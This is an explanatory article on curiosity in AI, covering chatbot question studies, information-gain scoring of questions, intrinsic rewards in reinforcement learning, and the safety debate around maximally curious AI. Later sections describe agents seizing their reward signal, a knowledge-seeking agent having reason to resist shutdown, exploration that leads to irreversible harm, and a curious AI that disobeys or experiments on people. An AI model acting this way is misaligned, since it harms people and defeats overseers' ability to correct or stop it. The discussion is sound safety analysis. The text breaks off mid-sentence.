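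The conversations are old, and the named models include GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2, so the results may not describe the models of late 2026. In OASST1, human volunteers wrote the assistant's side of the conversations, so it shows how people ask questions when they play the part of an assistant. Of the questions that GPT-5-mini classed as either curious or not, the curious share was 54% for GPT-4, 48% for Claude 2 and 20% for Llama 2 7B. Borah and colleagues warn against treating this as a ranking, since the models had different users with different requests. In WildChat, for instance, 70% of the questions that followed a user's argument or reasoning were curiosity-oriented. The percentages also don't measure how often each model asks questions, so a model that asked only one question in a thousand replies would score 100% if that question was a curious one.

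### What users did next

To test whether a model's curious questions make users more curious, Borah and colleagues paired each one with an ordinary question from the same model family on the same broad topic. They chose the closest match on features such as the length of the user's previous message and the question's position in the conversation, then compared the users' next messages.

In the three collections with real model replies, GPT-5-mini judged that users were more likely to express curiosity after a curious question. The difference was 12 percentage points in WildChat, 14 in ShareGPT and 10 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. In the human-written OASST1 it was 1.5 points and not statistically significant. The users also wrote longer messages with more words such as "why" and "how". They were slightly more likely to ask a question in WildChat but slightly less likely in LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT.

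Large differences remained between the matched pairs. Replies that contained curious questions were longer than their matches by 0.8 standard deviations in WildChat and 0.6 in ShareGPT, while researchers usually aim for a difference below 0.1. A longer reply gives the user more to be curious about, whatever question it contains. Borah and colleagues adjust for length when they count words and question marks, but their figures for judged curiosity are unadjusted differences between the matched pairs. They describe all of these results as associations, not effects.

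A follow-up over five later messages also calls for caution. It used a separate sample, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Users who had received a curious question expressed slightly less curiosity than the others in the first three messages, about the same in the fourth, and 1.4 points more in the fifth. All five differences are compatible with zero, and the first has the opposite sign to the main result, so random variation is a simpler explanation than the late emergence of curiosity that Borah and colleagues tentatively suggest.

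### When a question is a burden

Users may not want chatbots to ask them questions. Borah and colleagues showed 50 people in the US real messages to chatbots with three possible replies: a direct answer, an ordinary question and a curious question. People most often preferred the direct answer and most often found it the most natural. But they more often picked the curious question as the one that would make them keep thinking about the subject.

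People liked reflective and exploratory questions best and causal ones least. They were more willing to be questioned when they wanted advice or help with creative work or research than when they wanted an explanation. This makes sense because someone who asks how vaccines work wants the model to supply the reasons. If the model replies "Why do you think they work?", the user has to supply them instead.

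Borah and colleagues defined a useful curious question as one that makes the reader want to go on, that the reader thinks the model should or could ask, and that isn't annoying, intrusive or unsafe. By that definition, and based on participants' votes, 18 questions were useful, 39 were not, and 36 were undecided.

The design probably favours direct answers. Both question replies left out the answer, so people had to choose between getting help and being asked a question, although a chatbot could do both. The ordinary question was also sometimes a weak alternative. For someone afraid of regretting a career change, it was "Would you like me to give a straightforward answer?" The three replies always appeared in the same order, with the direct answer first and the curious question last, and position alone can influence a choice.

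### The value of an answer in bits

A question can sound thoughtful even if the asker would learn nothing from the answer. Expected information gain is an estimate, made before the answer is known, of how much the asker will learn from it. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) credits the idea to Dennis Lindley, who proposed it in 1956 as a way to choose experiments.

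Let *X* be the thing to find out and *H*(*X*) the asker's uncertainty about it in bits. A question has several possible replies *y*, each with probability *p*(*y*), and each would leave some uncertainty *H*(*X* | *y*). The expected gain is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty afterwards:

EIG = *H*(*X*) − Σ *p*(*y*) *H*(*X* | *y*)

Suppose there are eight equally likely answers, so that *H*(*X*) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

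- A yes-or-no question that splits them four and four always leaves four candidates, or 2 bits. The gain is 3 − 2 = 1 bit.
- A question that singles out one candidate has a 1 in 8 chance of settling the matter and a 7 in 8 chance of leaving seven candidates, or log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits. The average left over is 7/8 × 2.81 ≈ 2.46 bits, so the gain is about 0.54.
- A question whose answer the asker already knows leaves all eight candidates, and the gain is 0.

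Splitting the candidates evenly three times is enough to find the answer. Guessing one candidate at a time is sometimes quicker but takes longer on average.

In these examples the right answer to *X* fixes the reply. Often it doesn't, and then a second version of the formula is more convenient. It gives exactly the same number:

EIG = *H*(*Y*) − Σ *p*(*x*) *H*(*Y* | *x*)

Here *Y* is the reply. The first term is the asker's uncertainty about the reply, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain after learning *X*. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a game of guessing a famous person. Whether the person is European is uncertain beforehand (0.97 bits) and nearly certain once you know who it is (0.17 bits), so the question is worth 0.80 bits. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is almost as uncertain beforehand (0.89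 bits), but knowing that it is Barack Obama hardly helps (0.88 bits), so that question is worth only 0.01 bits. A method that scored questions only by how unpredictable their replies are would rate the two about equally.

Unreliable replies also reduce the gain. If one reply in ten is wrong, a question that splits the possibilities evenly yields 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, slightly less than the one-against-seven question yields when every reply is correct.

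### How good models are at asking

Researchers have used these calculations to grade models, usually in games where the possible answers can be listed or sampled. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) adapts the board game Battleship for two players. The Captain has to hit hidden ships on an eight-by-eight grid and may spend a turn asking a yes-or-no question. The Spotter, who can see the ships, answers it. For each question, a language model writes a short program that works out the answer on any board. The researchers run this program on a large sample of boards that fit what has been revealed so far, measure how evenly the question divides them, and calculate its expected gain from that.

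About 18.5% of Llama 4 Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's had an expected information gain of zero, usually because earlier answers had already settled them. Grand and colleagues then had the models propose several questions at a time and picked the one with the highest expected gain. This nearly eliminated zero-gain questions and raised the average gain by up to 0.227 bits, to 94% of what was achievable given the Spotter's errors. The models could evidently produce good questions but often didn't choose them.

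Winning the game depended on choosing where to shoot and when to stop asking, as well as on asking better questions. With further calculations to make those two choices, Llama 4 Scout went from beating people in 8% of games to beating them in 82%. GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, did at least as well without help as the average of the 42 human players. People also varied a lot, and those who asked more questions tended to aim better.

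Choudhury and colleagues found a similar gap in the game Twenty Questions. When GPT-4o was told only to ask informative questions, it identified the animal in 45% of games. Their program samples possible answers from the model, discards those that contradict earlier replies, and picks the question with the highest expected information gain. With this program, the success rate rose to 93% for animals and from 45% to 86% for celebrities.

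They also had GPT-4o choose the most informative of the same candidate questions itself, and it identified 70% of the animals and 50% of the celebrities. Much of the advantage therefore comes from doing the calculation explicitly. The filtering matters even more. When the program calculated the gain without removing suggested answers that had already been ruled out, success on animals fell to 25%, which suggests that choosing good questions depends on keeping track of what is already known.

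In everyday use, a model has to notice what a user has left out and ask a clarifying question. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests this with thousands of problems that each lack exactly one fact. In the simplest, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model must say how many she has now. It needs to ask how many she started with, since the problem already gives the number she ate. The model picks a question from a list, and its choice is correct only if the answer would make the problem solvable.

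The models, which included GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, chose correctly more than 80% of the time on school mathematics, but less than 50% of the time on logic puzzles and on planning how to stack blocks. Part of the drop comes from the number of options, which averaged three or four for the mathematics problems, 38 for the logic puzzles and 46 for the planning problems. But Li and colleagues also found that models could often solve the complete version of a problem and still fail to identify what was missing from the incomplete one. On the planning problems, the models rarely chose "not sure" even when it was an option.

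The newest model in these three studies is GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. It did much better at Battleship than the older models, so the low scores on logic and planning may well be out of date. Anyone can still use the same methods to calculate the expected gain of a new model's questions.

### Useful questions and curious ones

A Captain in Battleship asks about the ships in order to sink them, which is not curiosity in Golman and Loewenstein's sense. Either that motive or curiosity could produce a high score for information gain. The system that Choudhury and colleagues built is explicit in Amayuelas and colleagues' sense, but the program around the model does the computation, and does it in order to guess the animal. If developers used information gain as a training reward instead, the model itself might acquire a preference for it, which would be harder to find.

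Asking itself questions can help a model use what it already knows, even when it gets no outside information. In another experiment by Borah, Jin and Mihalcea, Llama 3 8B wrote one or two questions about a problem and answered them itself before giving its final answer. Its accuracy on three tests of cultural knowledge rose by one to three percentage points.

A curious question can also be useless for the task. Someone may want to know whether Obama likes thrash metal. That question scores 0.01 bits only because the target is the person's identity. If the target were the person's taste in music, it would be a very good question. Expected gain depends on what the asker is trying to find out, and in all of these studies the researchers chose that. The scores therefore measure how well a model pursues a question it has been given, not which subjects it would pick for itself.

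Researchers could adapt Amayuelas and colleagues' proposed test to Battleship. The Captain would choose between two questions that reveal the same amount about the ships, but one would also reveal the contents of a locked box that has no bearing on the game. If the Captain reliably chose that question, regardless of wording and order, it would be showing some interest in information for its own sake. None of these studies includes such a choice.

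The questions that show the least curiosity may be the most useful to the person supervising an agent. Suppose the agent with the folder of forty files asks, "Should the summary cover staff costs?" Borah and colleagues' scheme would probably classify this as task management. Yet the answer could settle whether the agent has any reason to open the salary file, and the user gets to decide before the agent opens it, even though the agent asked for information rather than permission. An agent that explored the folder eagerly and asked nothing would look more curious but give its user less chance to intervene.

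## Curiosity as a training reward

Developers can encourage an agent to seek information for its own sake by rewarding it for doing so during training. A formula scores each experience, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Researchers have proposed many such formulas since the early 1990s, and the choice of formula greatly affects what an agent does. Some have tried curiosity rewards on language models, but the clearest results come from simpler agents in small artificial worlds.

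The training method is reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Training adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to increase the expected return:

return = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the reward at the first step, *r*₂ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less. In a video game, the reward may be points. But an agent that has to find a key and carry it to a distant door before it scores may wander for a long time without any points to learn from. An intrinsic reward, computed from the agent's own learning or experience, gives it something to pursue in the meantime.

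### Five formulas

A count bonus rewards an agent for observations it has rarely made. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a version that Bellemare and colleagues proposed in 2016:

bonus = 1 / √*N*

*N* is the number of times the agent has made the observation, including the current one, so the first sighting earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Exact repeats are rare in a complicated world, so Bellemare and colleagues estimated an effective count from how much a predictor's probability for an observation changes after the observation occurs again. The bonus has a weakness, which is that it rewards variety more than repetition even when the agent can learn nothing from the variety. A hundred sightings of one symbol earn about 19 in total, while 25 sightings each of four symbols earn about 35.

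A prediction-error reward needs a model of the world that assigns a probability *p*(*o*) to each observation *o* before the agent makes it. The reward is the surprise:

surprise = −log₂ *p*(*o*)

Jürgen Schmidhuber used prediction error as a curiosity reward in 1991, and Pathak and colleagues built a curiosity-driven agent on the same idea in 2017. An agent often predicts poorly where it still has something to learn. It also predicts poorly wherever the world is random, and those errors never go away.

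Schmidhuber's answer to that problem, also from 1991, was to reward learning progress, an approach that Oudeyer and Kaplan later developed. The agent compares its model before and after an update on the new observation:

progress = log₂ *p*after(*o*) − log₂ *p*before(*o*)

An agent rewarded for improving its predictions earns little from what it already predicts well or can't learn to predict any better. The main drawback is the amount of computation required. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) points out that computing the reward usually means retraining the agent's model of the world over and over within each run.

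Information gain measures a change in beliefs instead of a change in predictions. The agent starts with a probability *q*(*w*) for each possible world *w*, and after an observation it has a new probability *p*(*w*):

gain = Σ *p*(*w*) log₂ [*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*)]

The average of this quantity over the possible observations is the same measure used to score questions in Battleship. Computing it requires listing the possible worlds and updating the probability of each, which is infeasible in most realistic settings, so practical systems approximate it.

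Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. It measures how much the agent's choice of action *A* can influence a later observation *S*:

empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

*I* is the mutual information, the number of bits that the observation reveals about the action, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions. An agent whose four moves lead reliably to four different squares has 2 bits of empowerment. An agent on ice so slippery that it slides at random whichever move it picks has 0 bits. Empowerment measures control rather than knowledge, so it is not curiosity in the sense used here, but researchers often study the two together.

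Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, compared rewards for information gain and empowerment on a grid with patches of ice and lava. Over 10,000 steps, the agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most but often slid off the ice into the lava. The agent rewarded for empowerment never left its starting place, where it was safe and had reliable control. An agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the grid and died less often relative to how much it discovered.

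An agent trained on empowerment need not stay put. In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), Ji, Lin and colleagues trained one in a survival game similar to Minecraft. With no reward for any task, it gathered wood, made tools, fought off zombies and, early in training, built a shelter. It unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier intrinsic reward. The researchers had to restrict empowerment to the agent's inventory, because an agent can otherwise score well by controlling meaningless details. That restriction presumably encouraged the collecting. It less easily explains the survival skills, but those make sense because an agent loses all control when it dies.

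### A coin that never stops being surprising

An agent trained to maximise its prediction error will keep watching a television that shows static, because it can never predict the next frame. Researchers call this weakness the noisy-TV problem.

A fair coin shows the same thing in numbers. Each flip has a surprise of −log₂ ½ = 1 bit, however many flips the agent has seen. If it knows that the coin is fair, it learns nothing from any of them. If it doesn't know the odds, the early flips teach it something. Suppose it begins by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and heads and tails have come up equally often so far. The expected values for the next flip, in bits, are:

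| Flips already seen | Surprise | Learning progress | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.007 |

Learning progress is higher than information gain because it includes some credit for fitting the flip the agent has just seen. Both shrink towards zero roughly in inverse proportion to the number of flips, so an agent that maximises either will eventually leave the coin alone.

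Elmoznino and colleagues prove that the formula for the value of a question also holds here, so expected surprise equals information gain plus the randomness that knowledge can't remove. For the first flip, that is 0.28 + 0.72 = 1 bit. After many flips, almost the whole bit is randomness.

Approximating information gain can bring the problem back. In the experiment by Mantiuk and colleagues, the estimate of information gain stayed high on the ice, although no amount of practice would have made the slides predictable. Elmoznino and colleagues considered an estimate that takes less computation. It comes from a sequence model, the type of network behind chatbots, which can improve its predictions from context without retraining. They prove that no reward built from a finite number of such predictions matches information gain in every environment. In simpler problems, where each result depends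 on the chosen action and the unknown facts but not on earlier events, one of their rewards approaches information gain as runs get longer.

### The alarm and the display

In October 2026, Viteri and colleagues published an example in which an agent must choose between playing with a lively display and learning a fact. A machine has a display and an alarm, which will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent permanently chooses whether to inspect the machine or play with it. If it inspects the machine, it learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then goes dark. If it plays, the display stays on and responds to button presses with digits, which the agent controls, and colours, which are random. The agent already knows exactly how the display works, so it has nothing to discover by playing. The agent can hear the alarm in either case.

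Viteri and colleagues compare the evidence from the two choices by asking whether one agent's record could be used to fake the other's. Someone with the inspecting agent's record could convincingly fake a record of play by flipping coins for the colours and copying the alarm signals. The reverse isn't possible, because the alarm may still ring later however long it has been silent, so in the worst case a guess at the inspection's result is no better than a coin flip. Inspection therefore gives strictly more evidence.

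An agent that maximises surprise nevertheless chooses play over inspection, however much or little it discounts the future. The first observation carries 2 bits of surprise either way. With inspection, one bit is about the alarm and the other is a random colour, while with play both are random. The formula scores the two observations equally. The display then adds another bit each time it changes, for as long as the machine runs.

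A count bonus leads to the same choice in any run of at least 64 steps, because the dark display keeps showing the same symbol. Empowerment does too, because controlling the digit with the buttons is worth one bit whenever the display is active, and an agent that inspects gives up that control.

Rewarding information gain favours inspecting the alarm over listening for it. Viteri and colleagues give the agent a prior (its starting probabilities) with a one-half chance that the alarm never rings, a one-quarter chance that it rings at the first opportunity, one-eighth at the next, and so on. This prior has 2 bits of uncertainty, and inspection removes one of them immediately. An agent that discounts future gains, or plans for any fixed number of steps, will therefore inspect. But if it adds up its gains for ever without a discount, inspecting and listening tie at 2 bits, because listening for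 ever also leaves no uncertainty on average.

The tie shows how demanding the standard is. After ten silent opportunities, a listener who trusts the prior puts the chance of a later alarm at 1 in 1,025. By that estimate, the agent that plays loses mostly time. Viteri and colleagues count this as a serious loss because they require the evidence to be good in every possible world, including those where the alarm rings after a million steps. The case against surprise, count bonuses and empowerment doesn't depend on that requirement, because agents trained on them would presumably skip the inspection even if it revealed something that no amount of waiting could.

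Rewarding changes in belief is not enough to fix this, because the formula for the change matters. In another of their examples, the world contains four hidden bits, which makes 16 equally likely possibilities. The agent can learn all four bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. For a change in beliefs from *q* to *p*, the total rewards work out as follows:

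| Reward | Formula | Four bits at once | Three bits in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) | 4 | 3 |
| Brier gain | Σ (*p* − *q*)² | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | Σ (√*p* − √*q*)² | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute change | Σ abs(*p* − *q*) | 1.88 | 3.00 |

With the Hellinger and absolute rewards, the agent gets more reward by learning less, because these rewards add up the distance its beliefs travel, and three short steps cover more distance than one large one. The expected totals for information gain and Brier gain depend only on where the beliefs start and end, so an agent can't raise them by taking a longer route.

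Viteri and colleagues formalize this as a theorem. The agent starts by giving some probability to each of finitely many possible worlds. A continuous, strictly convex function scores its beliefs, which means roughly that any evidence that might change the beliefs raises the expected score. If the reward is the total undiscounted rise in that score, a policy that gathers strictly more evidence always earns a strictly higher return. Information gain and Brier gain are both rewards of this kind.

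The guarantee can fail when there are infinitely many worlds, as the tie in the alarm example shows. Viteri and colleagues construct another score that works for any set of worlds, but they prove that no algorithm can compute such a score in general. Computable short-range versions gave mixed results. One gathered more useful evidence than Brier gain in 18 of 22 small test cases, but an earlier benchmark by the same team showed no wins over Brier gain. All the theorems assume an agent that maximises its reward perfectly, and real training may fall well short of that.

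### An agent that only wants to know

Developers usually add an intrinsic reward to a task. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, a 2011 paper by the computer scientist Laurent Orseau, instead describes a theoretical agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely and as well as possible. The agent needs no teacher or outside reward.

In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained the appeal of giving an agent knowledge as its goal. An agent that maximises reward may seize control of the reward signal, like a rat that keeps pressing a lever to stimulate its own brain. Knowledge is harder to fake, because an agent learns nothing from finding something it planted itself. Orseau thought, though he was not certain, that knowledge may be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

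The 2011 agent had a version of the noisy-TV problem. It worked only in worlds without randomness, and in random ones it could, as Orseau put it, "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) replaced this agent with one that maximises expected information gain over every world that a computer program could simulate, including random ones. They proved that the new agent doesn't treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict the results of even the actions it never takes.

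It also avoids traps it couldn't escape, since there would be little left to learn inside one. This depends on stating the goal correctly. Orseau told Muehlhauser that an agent whose goal was to predict everything might jump into a trap on purpose, because a place where every observation is the same is perfectly predictable.

Avoiding traps protects only the agent's own future learning. The same motive would give it a reason to avoid being switched off, if it could foresee that. Orseau noted that such an agent could predict an accident, such as a falling anvil, after which it would receive no more information. A shutdown has the same effect. The agent's behaviour after it has learned everything is also a concern. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), the information-seeking agent wandered at random around its ten-by-ten grid once nothing remained to discover. This is harmless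 on a grid, but around people the agent would have no reason to prefer a harmless action to a harmful one.

### Trying everything

An agent that explores only to earn more reward later can still come to harm. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a theorem about agents with a strong guarantee called asymptotic optimality. In any world that a program could simulate, the expected future reward of such an agent eventually approaches the best possible from its current position. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because that position may be a bad one. An agent stuck at the bottom of a pit satisfies it by earning as much reward as is possible there.

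The theorem assumes that rewards have a maximum and that the agent cannot earn close to it for ever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven Assumption. Under these assumptions, for any event that would show up in the agent's history of actions and observations, with probability 1 either the event happens or the agent eventually loses any recognisable opportunity to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. The theorem applies equally to an irreversible harm to people that the agent could observe.

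The proof first shows that the agent tries everything that remains possible, over and over. Suppose the agent has pressed a red button ten times, gained nothing and stopped. Everything it has seen is consistent with a world in which the eleventh press brings the maximum reward forever. In that world, never pressing again would be far from the best policy. The guarantee covers that world too, so the agent has to press again, and the same argument applies after each further press. It then follows that if each attempt has at least a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of avoiding one is below 0.7% after 500 attempts and keeps shrinking.

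This theorem concerns behavior over infinite time, and it applies to agents guaranteed to find the best policy in every conceivable world. Practical systems have no such guarantee, so the theorem doesn't imply that they will destroy themselves or anyone else. It also doesn't cover an agent that values only knowledge, although two of the three asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss explore in bursts exactly as a knowledge-seeking agent would. It does mean that developers can't offer this guarantee and also promise that the agent will stay out of danger in a world where mistakes are permanent.

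The theorem need not apply to an agent that stops exploring. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, maximises expected reward over all computable worlds but is not asymptotically optimal, and may stop exploring. In an example from the paper, one action always earns ½. A second earns 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but that time may never come. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever earn 1 falls to 1 in 103. Another attempt isn't worth giving up a certain ½, so the agent keeps choosing the first action. It may miss a higher reward, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable.

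Their own remedy is an agent called Mentee that leaves the exploring to a mentor, who could be a person. Mentee normally acts on what it already knows, but sometimes hands control to the mentor. The more information it expects to gain from watching, the more likely it is to hand over. They prove that Mentee's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of handing over falls to zero.

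They tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid where each square had a one-in-five chance of containing a trap with a permanent penalty. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

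Even then, only the exploration is safe. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could still destroy itself while acting on a mistaken belief, and the mentor has to be trustworthy. Other proposals let an agent take only actions that it can probably reverse, have it practise in a simulation, or let a person block dangerous actions. Blocking interferes less with the agent, but it works only if the person recognises the danger in time. In a forum post about the paper, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen says more bluntly that exploration isn't safe, so a person or another trusted party should do it.

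### Would a maximally curious AI be safe?

When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, he said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). His reason, quoted in another Fortune article (2023), was that a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity". He said that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together are probably less interesting than humanity.

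The knowledge-seeking agents provide the best defence of this idea. They have no reason to tamper with their own reward, and they avoid some irreversible mistakes that would lose them information. By similar reasoning, an agent that wanted to learn as much as possible would have a reason to preserve people, who are complicated and keep producing new things to study. Musk also argued that the alternative, programming morality into an AI, raises the question of whose morality to use. The blogger Scott Alexander rejects the plan in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), but he shares that worry and considers understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, so long as it isn't the only one.

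His main objection is that being interesting doesn't protect anyone. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and their experiments usually harm or kill the flies. A curious AI might find suffering as informative as happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might decide that it could learn more efficiently by dissecting a few thousand people and simulating the rest. The library argument fails here too, because an agent that has copied every book loses no information if the library burns.

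An agent that maximises information gain would also lose interest in a subject once it understood it well, just as the hundredth flip of the coin taught almost nothing. People would hold its attention for much longer than a coin, but Musk's argument works only if they stay more informative than anything the AI could replace them with. Alexander suggests that after a thousand years of studying human flourishing, the AI might see intelligent lizards as a better use of the planet.

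He also suspects that under most formal definitions of curiosity, something dull, such as random noise, scores higher than people do. That is true of surprise. Information gain does not reward noise, but it has a related flaw: the agent earns full credit for learning each of the four hidden bits, even though they are meaningless. A warehouse of sealed random numbers would offer it a vast amount of real information, and the formula gives those bits the same weight as facts about human life. Musk's argument works only if "interesting" means something close to what people mean by it, and writing that into a reward reintroduces the human values he hoped to avoid specifying.

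Developers can also reward behaviour that looks curious without knowing what goal the training produces. Alexander imagines an AI that explores jungles and distant moons during training but whose actual goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it might empty the solar system to make the answer simple. This is the same failure as when an agent whose goal is perfect prediction is drawn to a trap. Orseau and colleagues could prove that their agent avoids this failure because they wrote its goal as a formula, which nobody can do for a goal that a large network learns in training. The forum post *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* concludes that instilling maximal curiosity would be about as hard as instilling good values and would have a worse result.

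Musk may now rely less on the argument. In his critical summary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk and Other Recent Elon Musk Things*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads Musk as fairly unconcerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent.

Alexander's most practical point is that developers should build an AI that follows instructions before they try to make it curious. They can then instruct it to be curious, and tell it to stop if it starts experimenting on people. An AI whose only goal was to learn would have no reason to obey, except perhaps when obeying helped it learn.

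## Whether language models explore in order to learn

Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent explores because learning is its only goal. An agent built on a language model usually opens files, runs commands and searches the web because someone gave it a task. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current agents explore "stochastically", meaning they try varied things because they draw words at random from a fixed model, not because they expect to learn more from one action than another.

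The claim that language models explore in order to learn is about their computation. Most experiments on exploration measure behaviour, which can't show whether the claim is true but does show how widely agents explore and whether they use what they find.

### Five requirements for a curious agent

Amayuelas and colleagues took their requirements from decades of reinforcement learning research. Those agents usually started with no knowledge, had few possible actions, and learned how one state of a small world leads to the next. A language model starts with vast knowledge, acts by writing text, and may work in a codebase or a scientific literature, where it isn't obvious what to predict. The requirements therefore describe the whole system, and any part of it may meet them.

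In their example, an agent investigates a new material that cracks. The agent considers impurities and rapid cooling equally likely explanations.

1. **Predict the environment.** The agent predicts how the world will respond to its actions, such as whether a sample will crack when heated. Predicting its own next words doesn't count.
2. **Update from interaction.** Its predictions improve during the run because of what it observes there, not because of what it learned in training or looked up.
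3. **Act to learn.** It prefers actions that it expects to improve its predictions. If a sample is 50% likely to crack under either explanation, the test is worth 0 bits. If impurities make a crack 90% likely and rapid cooling makes it 10% likely, the test is worth 0.53 bits, so the agent runs that one.
4. **Retain the improvement.** What it learned still shapes later experiments after the original observations have dropped out of its context.
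5. **Choose what to investigate.** The agent decides for itself that cracking, or this material, is worth understanding.

An agent that explores stochastically might instead generate many explanations at a high temperature, test them in arbitrary order and add each failure to its context. It could still find the answer, but it would have no estimate of which test would be most informative.

Amayuelas and colleagues call a system that meets the first four requirements a curious agent in the "task-driven form". The fifth requirement applies only when nobody has given the system a subject. This definition of curiosity is broader than Golman and Loewenstein's, because an agent can meet the first four requirements while seeking information only to finish a task. The program that Choudhury and colleagues built for Twenty Questions comes close to meeting those four, and it asks questions only to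 name the animal.

In addition to the choice between equally useful actions, Amayuelas and colleagues propose tests for the other three task-driven requirements. In the first, the agent predicts what an action will do before taking it, and researchers compare the prediction with the result. In the second, the agent's errors on new cases have to fall further after a set of observations than those of an agent that didn't see the observations, because a language model may predict well from its training alone. In the third, the agent's accuracy has to hold when researchers clear its context but drop when they delete its saved notes.

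They find that neither Reflexion, which stores an agent's reflections on past failures, nor Voyager, which builds a library of working code, checks its predictions against results. Neither system can therefore choose an action because it would improve those predictions. The AI Scientist generates research hypotheses and AlphaEvolve generates programs, but both work on problems that people have defined.

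Three other systems do better. WorldLLM keeps written hypotheses about how its surroundings respond, revises them, and chooses actions using rewards computed from them. SENSEI trains a model of the world and seeks out situations where that model is uncertain. AutoDiscovery records how strongly a language model believes a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and uses the change to guide its search. It also comes closest to choosing its own subject, though only within datasets that people supply.

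### Learning without changing the weights

Amayuelas and colleagues consider the objection that agents with tools already interact with the world. They reply that an agent can act and observe without getting any better at predicting. They also consider the objection that reinforcement learning changes a model's weights. Ordinary training does this only between runs, so it can't revise a prediction in response to something the agent has just seen.

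The third objection, that a model's predictions often improve as its context fills, is harder to dismiss. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may satisfy the first two requirements. They argue that it fails the third requirement, because nothing makes the agent choose actions because they would improve its predictions, and the fourth, because the improvement is lost once the text that produced it is gone.

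Elmoznino and colleagues provide a way to check this. They took a small sequence model that had learned to predict from context, froze its weights, and used its predictions to reward a separate network for collecting useful data. Their main reward for an observation is the amount by which it helps the model predict everything that comes later:

reward = Σ [log *p*(later observation, with this one in context) − log *p*(later observation, with this one hidden)]

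The sum covers all later observations in the run. A random digit scores almost zero because hiding it doesn't make later predictions worse.

They tested the reward in three settings. In the first, the explorer had to learn the shape of an unknown function from measurements that were noisier in some places than in others. The second was Mastermind, the code-breaking game. The third was Alchemy, a game where the explorer combines stones with potions to work out the rules that transform them. In noisy versions of the games, one colour of peg or type of stone produced random results. A reward for surprise worked well in the games without noise, but in every setting with noise it produced explorers that did worse than random ones. The reward based on later predictions worked well in all the settings, with or without noise.

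This result weakens the argument from fixed weights. Neither the predictor nor the explorer changes after training, yet the explorer picks informative actions in a world it hasn't encountered. A fixed map from context to action can therefore include a preference for informative actions. Commercial language models might have acquired this preference too, since their developers train them on many tasks that reward finding things out. Nobody has demonstrated that they have, but by Amayuelas and colleagues' own rule for systems that people can't inspect, this doesn't show that the preference is absent.

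The result doesn't show that chatbots already explore this way, though. The sequence models learned from examples of the same kinds of world in which Elmoznino and colleagues tested them, and the explorer needed separate training. Large general-purpose models are often poorly calibrated by comparison. The method is also better suited to actions that don't affect one another's results, such as reading files, than to actions that do, such as editing code or sending emails.

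That leaves the fourth requirement, which looks too strict for a definition. A person who can't form new memories may still open a letter to find out what it says. Retention matters more for whether an agent's curiosity does lasting good, and an agent can retain some of what it learns by keeping notes.

### Adding a curiosity bonus to training

Some developers have added what they call curiosity to the training of language models, usually to make them better at mathematics. The standard method asks a model for several answers to the same problem. A program checks each final answer and gives it a reward *r*, and training then compares the answers with one another:

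advantage = (*r* − average *r* of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Models also tend to settle early on a few familiar ways of reasoning and rarely find new ones after that.

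Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration, add a bonus for answers that the model itself found improbable. For an answer of *T* tokens:

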